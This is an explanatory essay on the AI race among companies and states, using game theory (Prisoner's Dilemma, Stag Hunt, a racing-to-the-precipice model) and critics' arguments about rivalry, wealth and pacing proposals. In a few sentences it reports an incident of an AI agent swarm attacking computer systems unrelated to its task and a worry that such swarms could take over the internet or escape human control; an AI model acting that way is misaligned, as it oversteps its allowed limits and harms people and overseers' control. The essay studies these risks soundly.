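# The AI race as a coordination problem: zero-sum competition, the pursuit of wealth, and proposals for cooperation

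## What the terms mean and who is competing

The AI race is the contest among companies and states to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The companies compete for customers, engineers, computer chips and investors' money. Governments want the economic and military power they expect a lead in AI to bring. Many people inside and outside the industry fear that the race pushes participants to build powerful systems faster than anyone can make them safe, but they disagree about why this happens and what would stop it.

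Some critics blame the people in charge, who they say see AI as a contest with a single winner and run their companies to enrich the owners. Others think the race would trap even well-meaning participants, because anyone who slows down alone falls behind. Defenders of competition think it is worth keeping, partly because it can become a race to the top, in which rivals copy one another's safety practices to win staff, customers and reputation. The debate relies heavily on terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and people on every side use these terms loosely.

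A developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to beat rivals. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

### The competitors

As of December 2026, three American developers lead: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that the real contest is now between Anthropic and Google, because Anthropic has just gained access to the stock market and OpenAI would struggle to follow at a good price. That is a commentator's forecast, and OpenAI still has the dominant consumer product. Meta and SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's xAI, train their own models, while Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on other companies'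 models. The two leading states are the United States, home to all of these companies, and China. The Chinese government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the country's developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the capital spending (buildings, chips and other equipment) that five American companies plan for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The total, as much as $828 billion, is not far below the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. It includes some spending on things other than AI and excludes Chinese companies.

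### Zero-sum games and zero-sum beliefs

Game theorists classify a situation by adding up everyone's gains and losses. If a customer moves a $10 million contract from company B to company A, and the contract costs nothing to serve, A gains $10 million and B loses $10 million, so the sum is zero. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain equals the other's loss in every outcome. If A and B instead let each other use a patent, and A earns an extra $6 million and B an extra $4 million, the sum is plus $10 million and the deal is positive-sum. Competition can also be negative-sum. If each company spends $8 million on advertising to win a single $10 million contract, the winner ends up $2 million ahead and the loser $8 million behind, for a combined loss of $6 million.

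Whether a competition is zero-sum depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The customer who moved the contract presumably found A's product better or cheaper, so the move was positive-sum once the customer is included. In the third case, the advertising agency profited. The claim that AI is a zero-sum game is therefore incomplete until the speaker says who is counted and what they gain or lose.

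Part of what developers compete for is zero-sum. Market shares add up to 100%, so one developer can gain share only if another loses it. Pejic gives Anthropic 55% of what businesses spend on connecting language models directly to their own software, nearly double OpenAI's share. (The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and it misses much of Google's business, because Google bundles AI into its office and cloud products.) But competitors' revenues can all grow at once. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, and both were growing by roughly 50% a quarter. Another quarter at that rate would bring them to $25.5 billion and $15 billion, with the ratio between them unchanged. Military advantage resembles market share, since one state can be ahead only if another is behind.

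Rivals share other consequences of AI. If an AI system helps to find a cure, patients can benefit whichever developer built it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "an age of miracles" in a video for prospective investors, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That promise was a sales pitch, but the hope is common in the industry. A system that escaped human control, or helped someone start a pandemic, would also harm its maker's competitors along with everybody else. When one developer's speed adds to the risk of catastrophe, the hazard externality is the part of that added risk that falls on others. If a developer's haste adds $10 billion to the harm that the world should expect on average, and $1 billion of that would fall on the developer itself, the hazard externality is the other $9 billion.

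A zero-sum belief is a person's conviction that others can gain only at their expense, whether or not that is true. It is distinct from the payoffs, meaning what each outcome is worth to each party. A student who thinks the teacher grades on a curve may refuse to help a classmate for fear that the classmate's better mark would lower their own. If the teacher in fact grades against a fixed standard, the belief is false and the student gains nothing by refusing. The belief can also be correct, as it is for two finalists for one job. An executive's description of AI as a contest with one winner is therefore evidence of what the executive believes, but the payoffs still need separate study.

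### Rivalry and the pursuit of wealth

Wealth maximisation means running a company to make its owners' holdings worth as much as possible. For a publicly traded company, the usual measure is the share price. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that 1.127 billion shares had been sold at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion. The price reached $114.99 on the first day of trading, so shares bought for $83,000 in the offering were briefly worth almost $115,000. By mid-afternoon the price was around $95.

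A manager who maximises wealth tries to raise the company's share price and keep it high, which is different from making a profit this year. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran operating losses in the third quarter, and OpenAI's was about 24 times larger. Investors still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion because they expected future earnings. News about capabilities can change those expectations. Pejic attributes a jump in Anthropic's shares around 1 December partly to reports that its models might have broken some encryption standards, and partly to the company's inclusion in a stock index. Such explanations for a week's trading are always partly guesswork.

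Rivals are parties that want something they cannot all have, such as first place. Rivalry does not require owners or profits. Two charities can be bitter rivals for the same grant although neither has an owner to enrich, and the United States and China compete over AI without having shareholders. A company can also pursue profit without rivals, as a monopolist does when it charges customers as much as they will bear. Anthropic is a mixed case. In the notice that set its share price, Anthropic (2026) describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its owners, and gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A mission statement is weak evidence of conduct, but if this one is even partly sincere, a developer with aims beyond wealth is competing about as hard as any other.

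Keeping up with rivals can even make owners poorer, at least for a while. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to alarm at AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. In the previous quarter, four of the five big spenders had put more cash into buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Their managers could answer that the spending will eventually enrich shareholders, and one bad day on the market cannot show whether they are right.

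In practice, rivalry and the pursuit of wealth reinforce each other. Pejic claims that more money often produces proportionally better models. If that is even roughly right, a developer that wants to keep up, whatever its motive, has to raise capital, and investors will want a return. The remedies for the two problems still differ. Turning every AI company into a charity would not stop the charities or the two states from racing. Merging all the companies into one would end their rivalry, but the resulting monopoly would still have a strong incentive to enrich its owners.

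### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

Arguments about whether the race is a trap usually rely on two simple games. In each, two players, A and B, choose at the same time and without a binding agreement. A player cooperates by doing their part in a joint effort and defects by looking after themselves. The tables list A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers come from *The Stag Hunt* by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001).

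The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts each of two suspects, held in separate cells, to confess at the other's expense.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

When both players cooperate, each gets the reward (3). When both defect, each gets the punishment (2). If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation (4) and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff (1). If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. This can happen even if the players are not selfish, because the payoffs stand for whatever they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997)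 points out that people who rationally pursue any goals may achieve less of them in this way.

In the Stag Hunt, a game based on a passage in Rousseau, hunters can cooperate to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or hunt a hare, which any of them can catch alone.

| Stag Hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

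The reward is now 4 and the sucker's payoff is 0. The temptation and the punishment are both 3, because a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Because the reward exceeds the temptation, a hunter who is sure of the other's help has no reason to leave for a hare.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would drop from 2 to 1. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria. If both hunt stag, a player who switches alone falls from 4 to 3, and if both hunt hare, a player who switches alone falls from 3 to 0.

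In the strict sense, a coordination problem is a situation with several stable outcomes in which each party wants to do what the others do, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. The Stag Hunt fits this definition. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because it has only one stable outcome, and a player prefers to defect even when they know the other will cooperate. People also use the term more loosely for any situation where separate choices leave everyone worse off than an agreement would, which includes both games.

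The strict usage matters because the two games have different remedies. Stag hunters need confidence in each other. With these numbers, hunting stag is the better choice once the chance that the partner will do the same exceeds three in four (4 × 0.75 = 3), so a credible promise or a look at the partner's preparations may be enough. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, confidence in the other player does not help, and the payoffs have to change. A common rule, which in AI means one limit on speed that binds every developer at once, can change them if it carries a penalty. A fine of 2 points for each defector lowers the temptation payoff from 4 to 2 and the punishment payoff from 2 to 0, which makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does.

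*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) uses a similar comparison with a rowing boat. Two men who sit side by side with one oar each are in a Stag Hunt, because a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. If the same men sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, and a hot dinner is waiting on the far shore, each will row whether or not the other does, even though neither man's character has changed.

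Neither game is zero-sum, because the players' combined payoff varies with the outcome. The totals are 6, 5, 5 and 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 8, 3, 3 and 6 in the Stag Hunt. Believing that the game is zero-sum does harm only in the Stag Hunt, since a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma will defect either way. A stag hunter who mistakes the partner for an enemy will expect to be deserted, hunt a hare instead, and lose a stag that both wanted. How much attitudes matter to the AI race therefore depends partly on which game the race resembles.

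Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Skyrms compares a player who always defects with a "trigger" player, who cooperates until the other defects and never cooperates again. Two trigger players expect 3 points a round, or 7.5 each in total. A defector who meets a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and then 2 a round for an average of 1.5 more rounds, or 7 in total. Two defectors expect 5 each, and a trigger player who meets a defector expects 4. Because 7.5 is more than 7 and 5 is more than 4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt. If the chance of another round falls below one half, mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Even at 60%, cooperation is risky. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to be either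 type expects 5.75 from the trigger strategy and 6 from defecting.

Cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If a hunt needs ten partners and each independently turns up nine times in ten, all ten turn up only about 35% of the time. In some joint efforts, cooperators also risk more than a wasted day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with the example of disarmament. Everyone is better off if all disarm than if none do, but if one party keeps its weapons, it can subjugate the rest, who would have done better to keep theirs.

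## The view that rivalrous attitudes and the pursuit of wealth cause the race

Many critics of the AI industry think that attitudes matter a great deal. In their view people made the race, by treating AI as something to win and by financing it in a way that rewards whoever moves fastest, and people could also unmake it. The critics include a pope, a science fiction writer and an investigative journalist. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, but between them they supply four premises:

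1. The people who lead AI development see it as a contest with one winner.
2. Companies financed to maximise wealth reward speed and market share.
3. Both motives lead developers to take less care.
4. The motives come from culture and institutions, so people can change them.

If all four premises hold, changing attitudes and institutions would slow the race or make it safer. Each premise needs a different kind of evidence, and the critics have more evidence for some than for others.

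### A contest with one winner

The social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger gives the broadest account of the rivalrous attitude. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he defines a rivalrous game as one in which a group (a company, a country or even a single person) tries to get ahead in a way that can harm outsiders or something everyone shares. This definition is broader than that of a zero-sum game, because nobody has to lose yet, as long as the group is willing to let others lose. For example, two fishing fleets are playing a rivalrous game if they both grow rich while emptying the same sea.

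The journalist Karen Hao similarly compares AI companies to colonial empires in *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, the prologue to her 2025 book about OpenAI. Those empires seized land and labour and justified it by the need to compete with other empires. She writes that AI companies "posture aggressively about the need to defeat other empires", and that this talk both helps them justify what they do and drives them to do more of it. According to Tech Now's *Karen Hao*, a summary of her views, she believes OpenAI defined the pursuit of human-level AI as a winner-takes-all competition and then put speed ahead of safety. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his letter to the Catholic Church on AI, Pope Leo XIV (2026) attributes the race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets to a desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. He wants to "disarm" AI, meaning free it from this mentality and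 from monopoly control.

However, if executives talk about a race mainly to fend off regulators, they may not believe what they say, and changing their beliefs would achieve little. Private documents would be better evidence of their motives, as would a case where a developer turned down a deal that would have helped it because the deal would also have helped a rival. Hao's long reporting from inside OpenAI is the right kind of source, but it mostly covers one company.

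The critics would also have to show that the belief in a single winner is mistaken, or at least exaggerated. If the first developer to build a much stronger system could shut the others out, then leaders who expect a single winner are right, and a friendlier attitude would not change that. The journalist Robert Wright addresses this issue for states. In an interview with Lawfare about his 2026 book *The God Test*, he argues that framing AI as a race with China is self-defeating. He thinks that people need to improve morally, as well as govern better, to get through the arrival of AI.

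### Speed and market share

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow down. Dave Karpf, who writes about the politics of the internet, replied within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He describes the industry as a few companies in an outright race for market share and investors' money, with almost nothing to restrain them. He believes Amodei's worry is genuine. But Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, and Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

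Hao gives examples of competition redirecting work. When the Chinese company Baidu hurried to build its equivalent of ChatGPT, employees who were using AI to look for new drugs had to suspend their research and hand over their computer chips. Google merged its AI laboratories after OpenAI overtook it. Microsoft laid off ten thousand people at around the time it put $10 billion into OpenAI. Investors have rewarded the leaders. By the time Hao finished her book in January 2025, Microsoft's market value had tripled to more than $3 trillion since it partnered with OpenAI, and Anthropic was close to a deal valuing it at $60 billion.

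These cases fit the premise, but they don't separate the pursuit of wealth from rivalry. Baidu's managers may have moved the chips to enrich shareholders or to beat OpenAI, and the head of a state laboratory might have given the same order. Showing that the financing itself adds speed would require comparing developers that answer to investors with developers that don't but face the same rivals. It would also help to know what companies promote people for. A fast-rising valuation is evidence that investors pay for growth, but not yet that they punish caution.

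### Less care

The best-known account of how the pursuit of wealth erodes care, Chiang (2017), predates ChatGPT. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this a fair description of a technology start-up, which also pursues one goal and tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors. He argued that both lack insight, the psychologists' term for recognising one's own condition. An adult with insight can step back and ask whether the current plan is a good idea. Executives can do this in their private lives, but they gain nothing by it at work, and they lose the habit as they learn to let the market decide what "good" means. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted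 more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

Chiang was writing about technology companies in general, and he did not think superintelligent AI was a real threat. That opinion has become hard to defend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. But his account of the companies does not depend on his view of the technology, and executives without insight are more alarming if their product is dangerous.

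Schmachtenberger argues for the same premise from biology. Lions and gazelles are rivals, yet neither wipes out the other, because genetic change is slow and affects both. If lions become slightly faster, they eat the slowest gazelles, and the survivors breed faster gazelles. Technology breaks this balance. A lion that suddenly became a thousand times faster would eat every gazelle and then starve. Human rivals can make such jumps, and when one side does, the others copy the invention and improve on it, so everyone's power keeps rising while the planet stays the same size. In *How Not to Go Extinct*, Schmachtenberger concludes that "rivalrous dynamics multiplied by exponential tech self terminate."

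The argument is weak where it assumes that harm must grow along with power. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals for four decades, and each could have destroyed the other, but neither did. A defender could reply that they were lucky. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century, unless people keep lowering it. That is a good reason to worry about long rivalries, but it is far from proving that they all end in ruin.

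For AI, more direct evidence would be a case in which a developer shortened its tests, or released a model its own staff thought unready, because a rival was close or investors were waiting. The critics would have to weigh such cases against any in which fear for its reputation made a company more careful. Amodei, who leads an AI company, agrees with the critics that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make the risks worse.

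### Motives that people can change

Hao argues that nothing about the present form of AI was inevitable, and that it resulted from thousands of subjective choices by people who had the power to take part in the decisions. Chiang makes a similar point about capitalism, quoting the novelist Ursula Le Guin in an interview with e-flux (2024): "Its power seems inescapable. So did the divine right of kings." Leo XIV lists institutions that people once had to invent, such as the Red Cross and the 1951 Refugee Convention, and criticizes a "false realism" that treats war as part of human nature and peace as a dream. He calls for a realism that begins by identifying everyone's interests, fears and constraints to find out what they can achieve.

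In organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a 2023 conversation, Schmachtenberger uses the Sabbath to explain what he calls a multipolar trap, a situation in which many competitors each feel forced to do something that leaves them all worse off. He imagines a society with no day of rest, where some people work seven days a week and get ahead. They invest their gains, and soon anyone who rests has no say over their own life, so everybody works all the time and nobody sees their children. A compulsory day of rest, which biblical law backed with the death penalty, removes the advantage of working all week.

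The example supports the premise, but in a way that should make some critics uncomfortable. On this account, the Sabbath worked because it was a rule that bound everyone. Without that rule, people who had merely come to value rest would still have fallen behind.

The other difficulty is that institutions may change too slowly. Leo XIV apologises for the Church's record on slavery and admits that Christians took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that it was wholly incompatible with human dignity. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The critics therefore need cases where people changed a competitive institution within a few years and the change lasted even though some competitors held out.

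### Character, ownership and the economic order

The critics disagree about where the motives come from, and so about what to change. In 2017 Chiang put much of the blame on character. He wrote that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates assume a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because they behave that way themselves. He regretted the lack of regulation, but his main hope was that companies would have something like a personal wake-up call and rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it. He has since moved towards blaming the economy. TIME reports his argument that AI threatens to worsen inequality and weaken workers unless the structure of the economy changes. In an interview quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most anxieties about technology are really anxieties about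 "how capitalism will use technology against us".

The blogger Scott Alexander had already objected that this blames only one of several causes. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he agreed that capitalism resembles a runaway AI but added that evolution relentlessly optimises for reproduction and politics for getting elected. If he is right, AI developers in a society that abolished profit might pursue some other narrow target, such as votes or national prestige.

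Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not expect companies' character to improve and writes that big businesses will behave like big businesses. He would make AI companies liable when their products hack websites, with fines that could put them out of business, and he expects that they would then slow themselves down. This would address the hazard externality, because full liability would make a developer pay for the part of the risk that now falls on others. The fine works on both greedy and merely competitive companies, provided they want to survive. It works less well for the largest disasters, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth, and it would not restrain a government's own project.

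Hao sees concentrated power as the problem. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires* reports her account of how OpenAI moved far from its origins as a research non-profit under pressure from investors, and notes that she is reluctant to attribute this to its chief executive's psychology. She would strengthen privacy and intellectual property law, guarantee minimum wages for the people who label data, and fund research into smaller models and other approaches. Most of these measures would raise the price of the data and labour that developers now get cheaply. Racing would still be legal, however, and a government could exempt its own companies to help them win.

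Leo XIV writes that injustice comes partly from individuals' wrong choices and partly from economic and cultural systems that produce inequality "almost automatically". He calls entrepreneurship a possible vocation, but he points out that the main AI developers are now private companies with more resources than many governments, and he does not trust the market's "invisible hand" to direct them. He asks for strong laws, independent oversight, an international framework to curb the technological arms race, and politicians willing to slow things down. He thinks individuals also need a change of heart, and neither that nor laws alone would satisfy him.

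Schmachtenberger proposes the largest changes. He names separate nation states and private balance sheets as foundations of rivalry, and What Is Emerging's *Rise of the Emergentsia 2* quotes his rule that a better system must never reward winning at someone else's expense. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt suggested the milder course of getting money out of politics and charging companies for the damage they do to others. Schmachtenberger answered that this was formally impossible. He had argued earlier that people cannot prevent a harm while there is a strong incentive to cause it, because those who profit use their wealth to influence the law. This often happens, but "formally impossible" is a much stronger claim, and his own example, the Sabbath, was a law that held back competition. Rutt also thought the proposed replacement was still a very rough sketch, which is a serious drawback in a plan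 to replace the nation state.

### Founders with generous motives

One objection to this view is that several of the leading companies began with good intentions. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit with safety central to its mission, as a counterweight to more commercial companies. Amodei says that he and his Anthropic co-founders have tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". He also writes that he feels the urgency of AI's benefits partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Both companies still race, and if generous people race as hard as greedy ones, greed seems a poor explanation.

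The critics answer that institutions select and reshape motives. Selection can work even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten sincere founders start AI companies, and investors give most of their money to the two who promise the fastest growth. A few years later, those two lead the industry. Schmachtenberger gives a similar explanation of how Christianity, a religion of forgiveness, could have produced the Inquisition. He says that many interpretations competed, and the ones that told believers to kill their enemies and win converts did best in the short term, though they were no truer than the rest.

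On this view, the race changes people who stay in it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Karpf asks who will pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there, without anyone having behaved badly. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it audited. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks that leaders also deceive themselves. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), he argues that people and companies fall into grandiosity and self-protection, usually while struggling with others over limited resources, and that people hide this behind a flattering story about their motives. He adds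 that this has happened to him more than once.

All this is plausible, but it can explain whatever a founder does. A critic can say that a well-meaning founder who races has been corrupted, and that one who slows down is doing public relations. To be testable, the answer has to make predictions. It might predict that careful founders who take outside money gradually come to favour speed more than similar founders who refuse it, or that the most cautious employees are the first to leave.

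Another explanation for the race does not require corrupt motives. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Someone who believes that has an unselfish reason to hurry, because each month of delay would mean more deaths. He also fears that if careful developers hold back, authoritarian governments will get the technology instead, which can make staying ahead feel like a duty. These beliefs could be true even if, as a critic could say, they are convenient for a man whose company is winning.

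The appeal to institutions also weakens part of the critics' own case. If companies replace or remake careful leaders, a wake-up call of the kind Chiang hoped for won't do much, and the main cause of the race is the conditions in which people compete rather than their attitudes. Schmachtenberger seems to accept this, which brings him close to those who think the race would trap anyone. In organism.earth's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, he says that a technology that gives a competitive advantage "becomes obligate", because whoever refuses it loses.

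## The view that the race traps even careful developers

Scott Alexander, the blogger who thought Chiang blamed capitalism for too much, had already described such traps in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay named after a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem. He argues that a system can keep going without anyone wanting it to, even when everybody in it hates it. He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anybody who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Each citizen obeys for fear of the others, who obey for the same reason.

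Most of his examples involve competition. Rats on an island make art until there are too many of them for the food supply. A sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging then does better than the rest, and after a few generations no rat makes art. As in Schmachtenberger's society without a day of rest, those who give something up to get ahead force the others to follow. Everyone ends up ranked about where they were before, but without what they gave up. In the AI race, developers would give up care to gain capability, because the race rewards capability.

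This can happen even if no one is greedy. Alexander's clothing manufacturer might like to pay his workers more, but rivals with lower prices would then put him out of business, and the factory's new owner would pay the same wages as before. Many of those rivals might also like to pay more.

Alexander also says that one reason life is not already much worse is that companies have to please their customers. A coffee grower cannot sell coffee that tastes bad, but he might well use a pesticide that makes customers ill without their knowing why, or clear the habitat of a rare bird that neither his customers nor his workers care about. AI customers similarly notice when a model gives wrong answers, but they have much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

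The blog Nintil replied that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people behave completely selfishly, and that making them 95% selfish would be almost enough to let niceness win. Numbers help show whether such a small change in attitude could have such a large effect on a race.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. It began as an Oxford technical report and became a journal article in 2016. The race works as follows:

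1. Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
4. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
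5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

Enmity between teams is written as e. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. How much capability matters is written as µ. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and when it is small, a team can easily win by skimping on safety.

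In a race between two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time, nobody causes a disaster, and each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The careful team's payoff drops to about 0.41. It has the same incentive to cut, so total safety is not an equilibrium.

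To find out where the cutting stops, suppose both teams are at safety level s and one of them lowers its level by another 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, because a rival's success is worth nothing to it when e = 1, so the expected gain is 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, for an expected loss of 0.005. Cutting therefore benefits a team as long as s is above 0.5, and both teams stop there. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would expect if both had stayed safe.

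With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ ÷ (n × e), or total safety if that comes to more than 1.

In this example, the structural view is right that a developer who shows restraint loses the lead, but wrong that this doesn't make the world safer. If one team returns to total safety while the other stays at 0.5, the safer team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5% and its payoff halves. The chance of disaster also falls, though only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

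### What makes the race more dangerous

The chance of disaster depends on how many teams there are, how much enmity they feel and what they know. The table shows this chance for µ = 1, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
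| **5 teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, because they gain less by beating each other. More teams usually raise it. When nobody knows anyone's capability, each of five teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams.

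There is an exception when teams know only their own capability. Weaker teams then skimp more on safety, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win. If capability matters a great deal (µ = 5, with e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

The three researchers were surprised to find that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e = 1, the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success. If the leader then chooses a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up will overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.5. The leader has to drop to 0.3 before overtaking stops being worthwhile, and the chance of disaster is then 70%. With e = 0.5, the leader can stop at 0.6, because the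 runner-up now gets something from the leader's success. A smaller lead would force the leader to choose a lower safety level, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

Openness can still be better than secrecy. For two teams with e = 0.5, the table shows a lower risk when both teams' capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Secrecy also makes it harder to build trust. Real developers are only partly open, since they publish test scores but keep their strongest models to themselves for a while.

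The model is useful for showing what raises or lowers the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts for AI. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level once and knows exactly how dangerous its own shortcuts are. Real developers release new systems every few months, can learn from one another's accidents and disagree about the danger. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, which is too strong because customers will pay for an AI that reliably does what they ask.

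### Where attitudes come in

One of the main causes of the trap in this model is how much the teams mind losing to each other. When e = 0, a team gets a payoff of 1 from any AI that works, whoever built it, so it has no reason to take risks. The critics who blame rivalrous attitudes could therefore accept the whole model and argue for lowering e. Armstrong and colleagues recommend much the same, through building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

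But a developer can have high enmity without being hostile to its rival. A company that would go bankrupt if its rival won has high enmity even if the two chief executives are friends. So does a developer that expects its rival to misuse the technology, as Amodei does when he worries about authoritarian governments. Telling such people to be less competitive wouldn't address the problem, because they need a reason to believe that a rival's victory would be tolerable.

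Small changes in attitude also have small effects. If 95% selfishness means an enmity of 0.95, the risk of disaster for two teams that know nothing only falls from 50% to about 47%. Halving enmity removes the risk for those two teams, but five teams with the same halved enmity still face at least a 60% chance of disaster. Nintil was writing about human life in general, where the point may hold because people meet again and can punish cheats, but it does not apply to a single race for a very large prize.

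The model does not include the pursuit of wealth as a separate factor. In it, a lone team would choose total safety, because the only reason to skimp on safety is to beat a rival. In 2026, economists separately modelled whether a real monopolist would be so careful.

### Developers who say they cannot slow down alone

In 2026, people at the leading developers began to describe their own situation as a trap. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking Washington to back an international way to slow development. The signatories said no company could hold back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing was in everyone's interest.

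By September the warnings were stronger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, but he also believed Anthropic was trying its best. These views are consistent only if a company can try its best and still take part in something reckless.

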